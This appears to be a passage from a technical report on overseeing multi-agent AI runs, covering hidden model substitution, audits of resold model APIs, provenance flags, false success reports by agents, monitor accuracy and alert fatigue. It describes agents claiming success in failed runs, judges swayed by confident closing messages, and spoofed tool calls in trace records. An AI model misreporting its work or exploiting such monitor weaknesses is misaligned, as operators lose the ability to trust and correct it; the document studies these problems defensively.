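OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026, but there the requests did go to another model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first coding model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that field.

OpenAI applied most of these checks to whole accounts, so a switch could also affect a user's unrelated work. Users could regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

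OpenAI began rerouting Codex requests before it added notices for users. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user quoted the company's plan to add notifications to all versions of Codex. On 12 February, a user wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on Hacker News, that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. After turning on detailed logs, the user found GPT-5.2 listed as the serving model. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's description. At one stage, only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice. The request logs showed the serving model, but most users had no reason to check them.

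OpenAI's newer pages describe more explicit signals. If suspicious activity by an API customer passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model, and requests return a `cyber_policy` error. The forum thread quotes the same rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, so API customers may have received a clear error while Codex users got an answer from another model. In Codex, OpenAI now displays a message when a request needs an additional safety check, and the user can wait or retry with a faster model that may be less capable. If OpenAI can't safely provide the answer, it tells the user that the content can't be shown.

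### Arguments for and against disclosure

Users need to know about a substitution to judge the result. If Opus 4.8 read 26 of the contracts, the operator may want a lawyer to recheck some of them. Users also need to know who decided on the substitution. When a review misses a clause, the cause might be the developer's choice of fallback, the provider's classifier or the model the operator selected, and the remedy differs for each.

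Evaluations depend on disclosure even more. Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, because the classifiers send those requests to Opus 4.8. A researcher who didn't know this could publish Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's. With the original hidden safeguards, the researcher would have measured a deliberately weakened model and been unable to correct the result.

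The case for secrecy is that a notice also informs people who misuse the system. Willison's follow-up, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), reproduces Anthropic's explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said that it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them sooner, with very few false positives.

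That last claim is hard to check from outside, because users can't report a false positive they can't see. Understanding AI found an obvious false positive in the visible biology classifier when the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the question worked normally a day or so later. By August, Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

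Developers can also disclose a substitution without fully explaining its cause. Anthropic's notices include the two models and a broad category, but not the classifier's rules. This is enough for an operator to find and recheck the affected work. Anthropic also discourages large-scale probing by charging for refusals in some categories, which requires no secrecy. A notice still confirms that a classifier reacted, which might be a reason to say less about the category for a few very dangerous uses, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the substitution itself.

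### Audits of undisclosed substitution

A company that resells access to models may have a financial reason to hide a substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formalised the problem for customers, who pay for a named model but can inspect only the text they get back. The model name in a response is weak evidence of which model produced it. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a dishonest provider can return the requested model's name in its metadata, and can also recognise an audit and answer it with the genuine model.

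*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to proprietary models without documenting where they get it. The study identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints (individual models on offer) from three of the services. The test compared each endpoint's answers to a set of questions with the known response patterns, or fingerprints, of many models. Eleven endpoints (45.83 per cent) matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three deviated substantially from the official version.

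In a controlled test with known models, the fingerprint method wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest endpoints and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. At a 3 per cent false-alarm rate, chance would explain fewer than one of the 11 mismatches. But the test covered only six model pairings, and four of the mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A provider trying to cut costs would have little reason to make such a switch. Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint match supports a claim about the underlying model but doesn't prove it.

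Passing a fingerprint test doesn't guarantee the same quality either. All three services passed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent through each, compared with 83.82 per cent through Google's own API. This was one of the largest drops in the study. Whatever caused it, the services had apparently named the model correctly, so a notice of reduced service has to cover more than the model's name.

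*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) presents a cheaper test that uses trivial requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models' answers to these requests follow strong and distinctive patterns. With 40 combinations of question and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3 per cent, meaning that it wrongly rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same percentage of different ones. At these rates, if 5 of 100 endpoints used a substitute, the test would catch four or five of them and raise about seven false alarms. It is therefore better for choosing endpoints to study more closely than for proving fraud.

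Differences between providers can also be harmless. *DiFR* (2025) audited several hosts of one Llama model and found large differences, but cautions that a different tokenizer or prompt format could cause them. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of model providers, therefore penalises only undisclosed differences. A provider that uses less precise weights to save money can avoid the penalty by putting "FP8" or "Turbo" in the product name.

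### Detecting a substitute in one answer out of ten

A provider is harder to catch if it substitutes only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by running the advertised model locally and measuring how surprising each returned answer is to that model. For an answer of $L$ tokens (words or parts of words), the score is

$$z=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}}.$$

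Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, the negative logarithm of its probability under the advertised model. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that point when the advertised model generates the token itself. An answer from the advertised model should score near zero, and one from another model often scores higher.

Honest providers also change the output, for example by choosing a different temperature, the setting that controls randomness. These choices shift the whole batch of answers, while a partial substitution adds individual outliers. The method finds the temperature that brings the batch's total score closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if the count is higher than honest configurations normally produce.

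The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests detected a substitute. Long replies had up to 400 tokens and short ones up to 30.

| Advertised model and reply length | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
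| Gemma-4-31B, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

In tests on 26 honest endpoints, the audit's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. When the provider replaced 10 per cent of answers, two older tests, adapted to the same conditions, detected none of the substitutions in short replies. One of them, Model Equality Testing, missed only 18.67 per cent of substitutions in the controlled test by Zhang and colleagues, where the substitute answered every request. A detection rate therefore means little without the share of answers that the provider replaced. The previous version of Qwen also almost always went undetected in long replies when it ran on its developer's own platform, so the results depend on the host as well as the model.

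*API-TAIL* requires a copy of the advertised model, which customers don't have for Claude or GPT. Bruckner's method needs a trusted source for comparison, usually the original developer's API, so it can't easily check that developer. Cryptographic methods can offer stronger guarantees, but as *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes, they require the provider's cooperation. An audit also assesses an endpoint as a whole, so even after a correct alarm, the operator would need a notice to know which 26 contracts to recheck.

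### What a substitution notice should contain

The harness can assemble most of a notice from its own records. For the third batch, it would contain the following:

| Field | Content | Where the harness gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Claude Opus 5 | The original request |
| Served | Claude Opus 4.8 | The `model` field and the list of attempts |
| Reason | Safety classifier, category `cyber` | The fallback block, if it gives a category |
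| Affected outputs | 26 reviews between contracts 117 and 150 | The responses that Opus 4.8 served |
| Duration | From contract 117 to the end of the batch | The first and last of those responses |

If the switch is still active when the harness sends the notice, the notice should leave the end time open. The harness should also not copy the duration from a provider's general documentation, because sticky routing that is documented as lasting an hour may end early.

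The same fields work for other replacements. If the subagent reads an archived contract, "requested" is the current version and "served" is last year's. If the filter that hides bank details is missing, "served" is "no filter", and the affected outputs include every message that left the system while the filter was missing. A hidden change like the one Anthropic first planned for Fable 5 can appear in a notice only if the provider reports it.

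### Carrying a degraded flag downstream

A notice in the third subagent's record won't help someone who reads only the final report. The harness should therefore attach a degraded flag, with a link to the notice, to each of the 26 reviews. Whenever a later step uses a flagged review, its output should inherit the flag. If $N(o)$ is the set of notices that arise while the system produces an output $o$, and $I(o)$ is the set of inputs it uses, then the full set of notices for that output is

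$$D(o)=N(o)\cup\bigcup_{i\in I(o)}D(i).$$

A finding about contract 12 doesn't need a flag, because Opus 5 read that contract, but a finding about contract 130 does, because Opus 4.8 read it. The statement that nine contracts allow a price rise without notice also needs a flag, even if Opus 5 found all nine, because the total would be wrong if Opus 4.8 missed such a clause in any of its 26 contracts.

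Almost any overall conclusion will inherit a flag under this rule. As with unread contracts, the final report should therefore give the size of the affected part, which code can calculate from the notices:

```
Reviewed                    188
  by the requested model    162
  by a substitute            26   contracts 117, 118, 120, ... 150
Requested                   Claude Opus 5
Served                      Claude Opus 4.8
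Reason                      Safety classifier, category "cyber"
```

A model that summarises the reviews should not be able to remove the flag, because the flag records which model did the work, regardless of quality. The summarising model could easily conclude that the switch made no difference, and it may be right, since Opus 4.8 can probably recognise most price clauses. Code should clear the flag only when the requested model has repeated the review or the operator has accepted the substitute, and the notice should stay in the trace in both cases.

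Flags also have to be kept after the run ends. If the subagent marks contract 130 as "checked" in the store, next month's run may skip it. The store should therefore keep the serving model's name and the link to the notice alongside that mark. Otherwise, the next report will count the contract as an ordinary review.

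## Checking a reported status against evidence

A "checked" mark in the store, a degraded flag and a status record are all claims that can be false, so the operator needs evidence from another source before relying on one. That evidence is more reliable when the reporting agent had less influence over it.

| Evidence | In the contract review | Who produces it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
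| The agent's own statement | "50 reviewed, no problems" | The subagent | Whatever the subagent omits or gets wrong |
| The trace | 50 requests, 12 blank replies | The harness | Marks that the store acknowledged but didn't save |
| Another model's judgement | "The batch looks complete" | A judging model that reads the trace | The same marks, and anything the judge overlooks |
| The state of the outside system | 35 contracts carry the mark "checked" | The store | Work that leaves no mark, such as careful reading |

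A judging model takes no part in the work, but its verdict is not fully independent of the agent because it is usually based on the trace, which includes the agent's own messages. The judge also can't recover facts that the trace omits. Advani's study of false success measured how reliable such verdicts are.

### Claims of success in failed runs

In tau2-bench, agents handle requests from a simulated customer. After each run, a program compares the final state of the environment with the state the task required. Advani collected 9,876 published runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 of them failed.

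Advani then searched the closing message of each failed run for phrases indicating completion ("successfully", "all set") and phrases indicating failure or a handover ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human"). Advani classed the 616 runs with only completion phrases as false successes, the 753 with only failure or handover phrases as honest failures, and the remaining 361 as ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | Honest failures, share of failed runs | False successes, share of failed runs | False successes, share of all runs |
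|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 38% | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 28% | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 79% | 3% | 0.4% |

The last column is calculated from the others and is the relevant one for an operator who doesn't yet know which runs failed. The share of failures that were false successes also differed widely between models. It was 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to write out reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

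Human labels for 200 of the failed runs matched the phrase search in 91.5 per cent of cases. The search may still overcount false successes, because it covers only the closing message, while the program checks the whole task. For example, an agent that issues a refund and truthfully reports it, but forgets to change the customer's address, would fail the task and could be counted as a false success.

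The second dataset avoids this reliance on wording. In AppWorld, coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments or music, and end by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished. The other two filled in the status field in 1,879 failed runs, and wrote "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8 per cent). They wrote "success" 2,014 times in total, so about 71 per cent of those reports were false. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all far behind current ones, so the rate may be much lower today.

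### What AUROC measures

A monitor usually gives each run a score, with higher scores for more suspicious runs. Advani compared monitors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(s_F>s_T)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_F=s_T).$$

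Suppose the monitor gives two false successes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true successes scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each false success with each true one makes six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three true successes' scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the monitor tends to score true successes higher than false ones.

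AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when false successes are rare.

### Judging models and word counts

Advani tested five judging models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on about 200 false and true successes from tau2-bench. Each judge was tested with five prompts. One left out the agent's closing message, another left out everything the agent had written, and a third added a checklist. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, which the agents never had. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, scored 0.640, and many scored close to 0.5.

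The much simpler alternative used TF-IDF, a method that counts the words and pairs of words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. A standard classifier then learns which of them predict false success. On tasks not in its training data, the classifier that Advani used for the main comparison reached 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld, where it counted calls to the apps instead of words. A neural language model with 184 million parameters did no better.

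The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labelled runs of the same benchmark, while the judges were given no examples. The classifiers might also have learned the phrases that Advani used for the labels, but this probably explains little of the result. Removing the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and a classifier that was not given the closing message did almost as well as one that was.

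All 1,879 AppWorld runs failed, so the 0.95 only measures how well the classifier separated false successes from failures that the agent had admitted. An operator can already make that distinction by reading the status field. The AppWorld result doesn't test the harder task of telling a false "success" from a true one.

Advani's claim that the tau2-bench classifier catches four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge also needs correcting. When each monitor flagged the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs, the classifier caught 72 per cent of false successes with a precision of 50 per cent, and the judge caught 13 per cent with a precision of 58 per cent. If a monitor flags a share $f$ of runs with precision $P$ and recall $R$, the share of false successes in its data is

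$$\pi=\frac{fP}{R}.$$

This gives a false-success rate of about 7 per cent in the classifier's data and 45 per cent in the judge's. At the 45 per cent rate, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs could have caught only 22 per cent of the false successes.

A fairer comparison would use data with 7 per cent false successes for both monitors. If their scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, flagging a tenth of the runs would catch about 46 per cent of false successes with the classifier (AUROC 0.83) and about 21 per cent with the other monitor (AUROC 0.64). The classifier would still be better, but it would catch only about twice as many. Its published catch rate of 72 per cent corresponds to an AUROC of 0.94, which it reached only when training and test runs could share tasks.

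The classifier also needs retraining for each kind of work. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, it reached an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples each of true and false reports from the new domain raised the simplest version to between 0.79 and 0.83. For the contract review, someone would first have to find 50 to 100 false reports. The classifier transferred better to new models, with an average AUROC of about 0.9 on model families absent from training.

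### Why the judges were misled

The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. Three of them rated runs that ended with phrases like "successfully processed" as more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, although all of these runs had failed. The AppWorld runs had no closing messages, so the judges saw only the list of calls and took long, complex lists as a sign of success. Adding a warning to the prompt that reading data can't complete a task that requires a change raised GPT-4o's score from 0.394 to 0.537 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.368 to 0.274.

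Confident wording can't be the whole explanation, because no judge scored above 0.605 even when Advani removed everything the agent had written. The judges still had to work out the right outcome from the tool results, which is hard without knowing the task's hidden requirements.

Advani argues that judges had this information and failed to use it, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with the full specification and 0.640 without it. But the prompt without the specification also left out the closing message. When both prompts included the message, the specification raised the score from 0.576 to 0.632, so it probably helped a little. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody has repeated the test with current ones.

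### The telecom exception

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the environment. In the telecom tasks, which include repairing a phone's settings, the simulated customer can also check the environment's state, and false successes fell to 3 per cent of failures. An agent is less able to pass off a failed repair as a success when the customer can reply that the phone still doesn't work.

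This explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the study, and its 3 per cent comes from 15 runs. An agent that fixes a phone also gets different feedback from one that issues a refund. Agents failed half as often in telecom, so the failures there may have been of a different kind. The phrase search could also contribute, because several of its patterns refer to refunds, bookings and orders. Advani calls the result a hypothesis for further study. A proper test would run the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can check the outcome and once with one who can't.

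### Postconditions

Operators can already use the harness as a second party to check an agent's reported status. The harness can test postconditions, which are statements that must be true of the outside system once a task is finished. Unlike a schema check, which validates a single reply as it arrives, a postcondition check covers the result of the whole task.

The third subagent's status record lists 38 contracts that it marked as "checked". Let $M$ be that list and $S$ the set of contracts that carry a new mark in the store. The harness computes two differences:

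$$M\setminus S\quad\text{and}\quad S\setminus M.$$

The first contains changes that the subagent claimed but the store doesn't show. The second contains changes that the subagent made without reporting them. If the store saved only 35 of the marks, the result might be:

```
Claimed      38 contracts marked as checked
Found        35
Missing      104, 129, 147
Unreported   none
```

Reading the marks back through the tool that replied "ok" could repeat the same mistake, so the harness should query the store by another route. If the marks seem to be missing, the harness should check again after a minute before it raises an alarm, because some stores save changes with a delay. Each mark should also carry the run's ID, because otherwise marks left over from last month would satisfy the postcondition even if the subagent had done nothing.

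Reading a contract changes nothing in the store, so no postcondition on the store can confirm that a subagent read it. The closest available check is the harness's coverage count, which shows only that the subagents received the texts. To test whether they also read them carefully, the operator could mix ten contracts with known price clauses in with the 200. If the subagents find only six of those clauses, they have probably missed clauses in the real contracts too. Code then has to remove the planted contracts from the totals.

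Checking postconditions also does not show how an agent reached the right state. Advani cites a study of an earlier version of the same benchmark, in which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found procedural violations in 27 to 78 per cent of the runs that counted as successful. For example, an agent might skip an identity check and still issue the correct refund, and only the trace would show the omission.

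### Trace standards

A program can check a trace only if it knows where to find each fact. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that software records about its own operation, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for agents. A span is the record of one operation, with a start, an end and a set of attributes, and spans can contain other spans. The third batch could look like this:

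```
invoke_workflow   contract review
  invoke_agent    subagent 3
    chat          requested model: claude-opus-5
    execute_tool  contract 111
    execute_tool  contract 112      (blank reply)
    execute_tool  contract 113
```

OpenTelemetry has an attribute for the kind of error, `error.type`, which it requires only if an operation ended in an error. The store marked its blank replies "ok", so the span for contract 112 would look exactly like the spans around it. If the harness turns blank replies into errors, it can also set `error.type` to a custom value such as `no_text_returned`, and any program that reads OpenTelemetry data can then find the 12 spans.

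The standard has no attribute for partial coverage. A workflow span has a name, an optional error type and optional messages, so the harness would need an extra field to record that the run covered 188 of 200 contracts. Messages, including tool results, are not recorded by default because they may contain personal data. This protects the suppliers' data, but without the messages an auditor can't tell from the trace that a reply was blank. The harness could record each message's length and a hash, a short code that changes whenever the text changes, without storing the text.

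These names may still change. OpenTelemetry gives the conventions the status "Development" and has moved them to their own repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). According to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, the move happened in June 2026 and the new repository had no official release by 21 August.

### Connecting claims to evidence

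Even a complete trace is hard to use when an operator wants to check one sentence of a report. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs beside a coding agent and builds a graph from its session. The bottom layer contains trace records, which ordinary code copies from the transcript. Above it, evidence nodes each hold one unit of work, such as a command with its output, and workflow nodes group the evidence into phases such as inspection or validation. Labelled links connect the nodes. For example, a command "produces" a table, the table is "checked by" a test, and both "support" a claim.

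In one of the two case studies, an agent analysed air-quality data. Its first script failed because a software library was missing. A reviewer could follow the links from the final claim back to the plot, the successful second run, the repair and the original failure. In the other, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. After the tests passed, the agent noticed a problem with missing nodes and added another test. The final report mentions one successful test run, but the graph shows which test covered which behaviour.

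Fixed rules produce only the trace records. A model decides how to group them and which links to draw, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these choices can be wrong or vary between attempts. They didn't measure how often this happens, or whether reviewers found more errors with the graph than without it. In the contract review, a model could easily link all 50 tool replies to the claim "50 reviewed", including the 12 blank ones. Having code count the valid replies is a safer way to check a claim about quantity.

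*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) measured how well an agent can judge whether evidence supports a claim when code can't check it by counting. The test used 2,335 claims from three fact-checking collections. The agent chose the right relation between claim and evidence 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 38.3 per cent for the best method without an agent. It sent 1,270 of 1,435 problematic claims back to the author, but also 295 of 900 supported ones.

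Problematic claims made up 61 per cent of that collection. If only a tenth of an agent's claims were problematic and the error rates stayed the same, about three quarters of the claims sent back would be sound. The operator would have less to check than if they reviewed every claim, but would still spend most of the time on sound claims.

### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

Checking a reported status against a trace assumes that the trace is genuine. METR found spoofed tool calls in some transcripts of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, so a component that the agent can't control should write the trace.

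*Assay* (2026), a system for software development, keeps its evidence in an append-only file and signs each line with a secret key. If the process that runs the agent's tool calls holds the key, the agent never sees it and can't forge a line. Signatures alone don't reveal a deleted line, so a system should also number the lines consecutively or keep a second copy elsewhere.

*AEP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent networks, uses a ledger that counts an exchange only if the sender has recorded sending the message and the receiver has recorded the matching receipt. If the third subagent's warning about 12 contracts has a sending record but no receipt, it got lost on the way. Matching records prove only that a message arrived, not that it is true, so the false message "50 reviewed" could also have them.

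### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Once the operator knows that a run failed, they need to find where it went wrong, which researchers call failure attribution. Advani points out that failure attribution methods start from a failure that someone has already noticed, so they can't replace the checks above.

Two papers define the step at fault differently. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Suppose that success means reading all 200 contracts, and that the store would have returned a missing text on a second request. The third subagent made 12 mistakes, one for each missing text it didn't request again. Correcting any one of them still leaves 11 contracts unread, so none of them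 is the step at fault under the first definition. Under the second, the step at fault is the orchestrator sending the final report, because until then it could still have sent a subagent back for the missing texts. Neither definition identifies the 12 mistakes, though an operator would want to know about all of them.

The standard test for identifying which agent and step caused a failure is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 2025, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. Current models do much better on the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on short runs averaging 9 steps and long runs averaging 29.

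| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |

The percentages fit a sample of 63 short and 28 long runs, so the gap between 35.7 and 39.3 per cent would be one long run. With only 28 runs, the true accuracy behind a result of 35.7 per cent could be anywhere from about 21 to 54 per cent. The runs are also old, and newer agents may make subtler mistakes. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that the collection holds 184 failures from two agent systems, both of which used GPT-4o.

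Zheng and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activity of small open models, to pick out the faulty step. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe was right in 47.6 per cent of short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models hold more information about the fault than their answers show. But the probe was trained on labelled runs, and it may have learned shortcuts such as where in a run mistakes usually occur. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) uses position in the run to refine the scores of a small specialised model. It outperformed methods based on language models and took 79 per cent less time than the fastest of them.

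Keeping better records may help more than using better models. Zheng and colleagues cite *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which found that complete traces can substantially improve attribution.

### Runs with several errors

*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that each failure has one cause. Its method first learns from annotated runs which types of error tend to precede others. To test whether one type leads to another, a model repairs the earlier error and the run continues with all tool replies unchanged. If the later error then tends to disappear, the link counts as causal. A judging model uses these links, along with weaker statistical ones, to make a first list of the errors in a new run and then look for others that often follow them.

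The method improved the identification of error types more than the location of errors. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of general assistant tasks, the F1 score for error types, which combines precision and recall, rose from 33.5 to 42.1 per cent, while location accuracy fell from 35.7 to 30.2 per cent. The model got both right for 15.3 per cent of errors on these tasks, and for only 2.0 per cent on software tasks with long traces. These scores cover several errors per run and aren't comparable with those on Who&When.

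*EDGE* raised the F1 score for most models on the failure list by Cemri and colleagues, but its best accuracy was below the 69.5 per cent that a program would get by answering "no" to every question. Most failure types are absent from most runs, so a judge can score well on accuracy without finding any failures.

With results like these, a reader can use an attribution model to decide where to start reading a trace, but not to settle which agent was at fault. The contract review doesn't need an attribution model for its 12 blank replies, because the status record already lists the contracts and the tool call numbers.

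### Breaking a component on purpose

A run with no failure notices may have had no failures, or its reporting channel may be broken. Testers can distinguish these cases by fault injection, which means deliberately breaking a component. Suresh Babu and Agrawal injected faults to find out how well their orchestrator recovered. To test the reporting channel, the tester instead records whether the right notice reaches the operator, even if the system recovers.

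| Deliberate fault | Notice that should arrive |
|---|---|
| The store returns three blank texts marked "ok" | Three contracts not reviewed, by number |
| The third subagent stops after 20 contracts | 30 contracts unread or reassigned |
| An older model answers five requests | Both model names and the five affected reviews |
| The store acknowledges a mark but doesn't save it | One claimed change missing from the store |
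| The alert service is down | A message through a second channel |

Each test should run from the broken component to the operator's inbox, because testing each program separately would miss notices lost between them. Wu requires every new check to first catch a deliberate violation, which tests the check but not the delivery of its alarm. A separate program should keep a list of expected notices and compare it with those that arrive before a deadline.

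The models shouldn't be able to tell that a fault is deliberate, or they might report it more carefully than a real one. The harness can keep the list of injected faults outside their context and remove the test items from the final figures. The tester also needs runs without faults, because a system that reports three unread contracts in every run would pass the first test in the table. Tests that involve a model need dozens of repetitions with different wording.

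If a notice doesn't arrive, the tester can inject the same information further along the channel. If the tester writes the three contract numbers directly into the third subagent's status record and the operator then receives the notice, the information must have been lost between the store and the record. The tester can find a consistent fault among the seven steps from tool to reader in about three tests by starting in the middle and halving the remaining steps each time.

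## How much to tell the operator during a long run

If every notice goes to the operator's inbox, there may be more than anyone can read. How many to send depends on how often alerts are correct, how people react to frequent alerts, and how much harm a delay in handling a problem would cause.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an agent system takes $N=1{,}000$ steps an hour and a share $p=0.005$ of them have a real problem. A detector catches each problem with probability $d=0.9$ and raises a false alarm on each sound step with probability $f=0.05$. The number of alerts per hour is

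$$A=N\bigl[pd+(1-p)f\bigr]=4.5+49.75\approx54,$$

and the share of alerts that are real is

$$P=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}\approx8\%.$$

The table shows what happens when the detector changes.

| Problems caught | False-alarm rate | Alerts per hour | Share real | Problems missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 54.3 | 8% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 5% | 54.8 | 9% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 9.5 | 47% | 0.5 |
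| 70% | 0.5% | 8.5 | 41% | 1.5 |

Most alerts are false alarms because there are 199 sound steps for every faulty one. Catching every problem barely raises the share of alerts that are real, while cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it almost sixfold. A stricter threshold usually also misses more problems, as in the last row, but it can still be worthwhile because an alert only helps if someone has time to check it. At two minutes per alert, checking 54 alerts an hour would take 108 minutes, while checking 9.5 would take 19.

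### Evidence from laboratories and control rooms

In Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments on this kind of monitoring, people watched a clock hand that moved in equal steps and had to press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

False alarms also make people less likely to respond to true ones. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, students worked on a task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. If an operator did the same and couldn't tell real alerts from false ones, they would act on only about 7 per cent of real problems with the first detector in the table ($0.9\times0.083$) and about 43 per cent with the third, although the third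 catches no more problems.

People also check less when automation seems dependable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers detected about 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33 per cent when it stayed constant. Volunteers did not have this problem when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

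Process plants have set limits on alarm rates based on such experience. EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, rates an average of less than one alarm in ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2, an American standard, lists about six alarms an hour as acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. The first detector, with nearly one alert a minute, is close to the rate that EEMUA 191 rates very likely to be unacceptable. The third detector's rate falls between the two ISA-18.2 levels.

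These limits may be too generous for agent supervision. A plant operator sits at a console, has training for each alarm and usually knows the required response. The person responsible for an agent run is often doing other work, and one notice may require reading several contracts. But an operator can pause most agent runs without harm, which is rarely true of a chemical reactor. A notice can also include evidence that helps the operator judge it, unlike the alarms in the 1995 experiment.

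### Permission prompts and code reviews

Direct evidence on people who supervise agents comes mainly from coding. Claude Code's manual mode prompts the user to approve commands before they run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users approve them carelessly.

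To test how carefully people read, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

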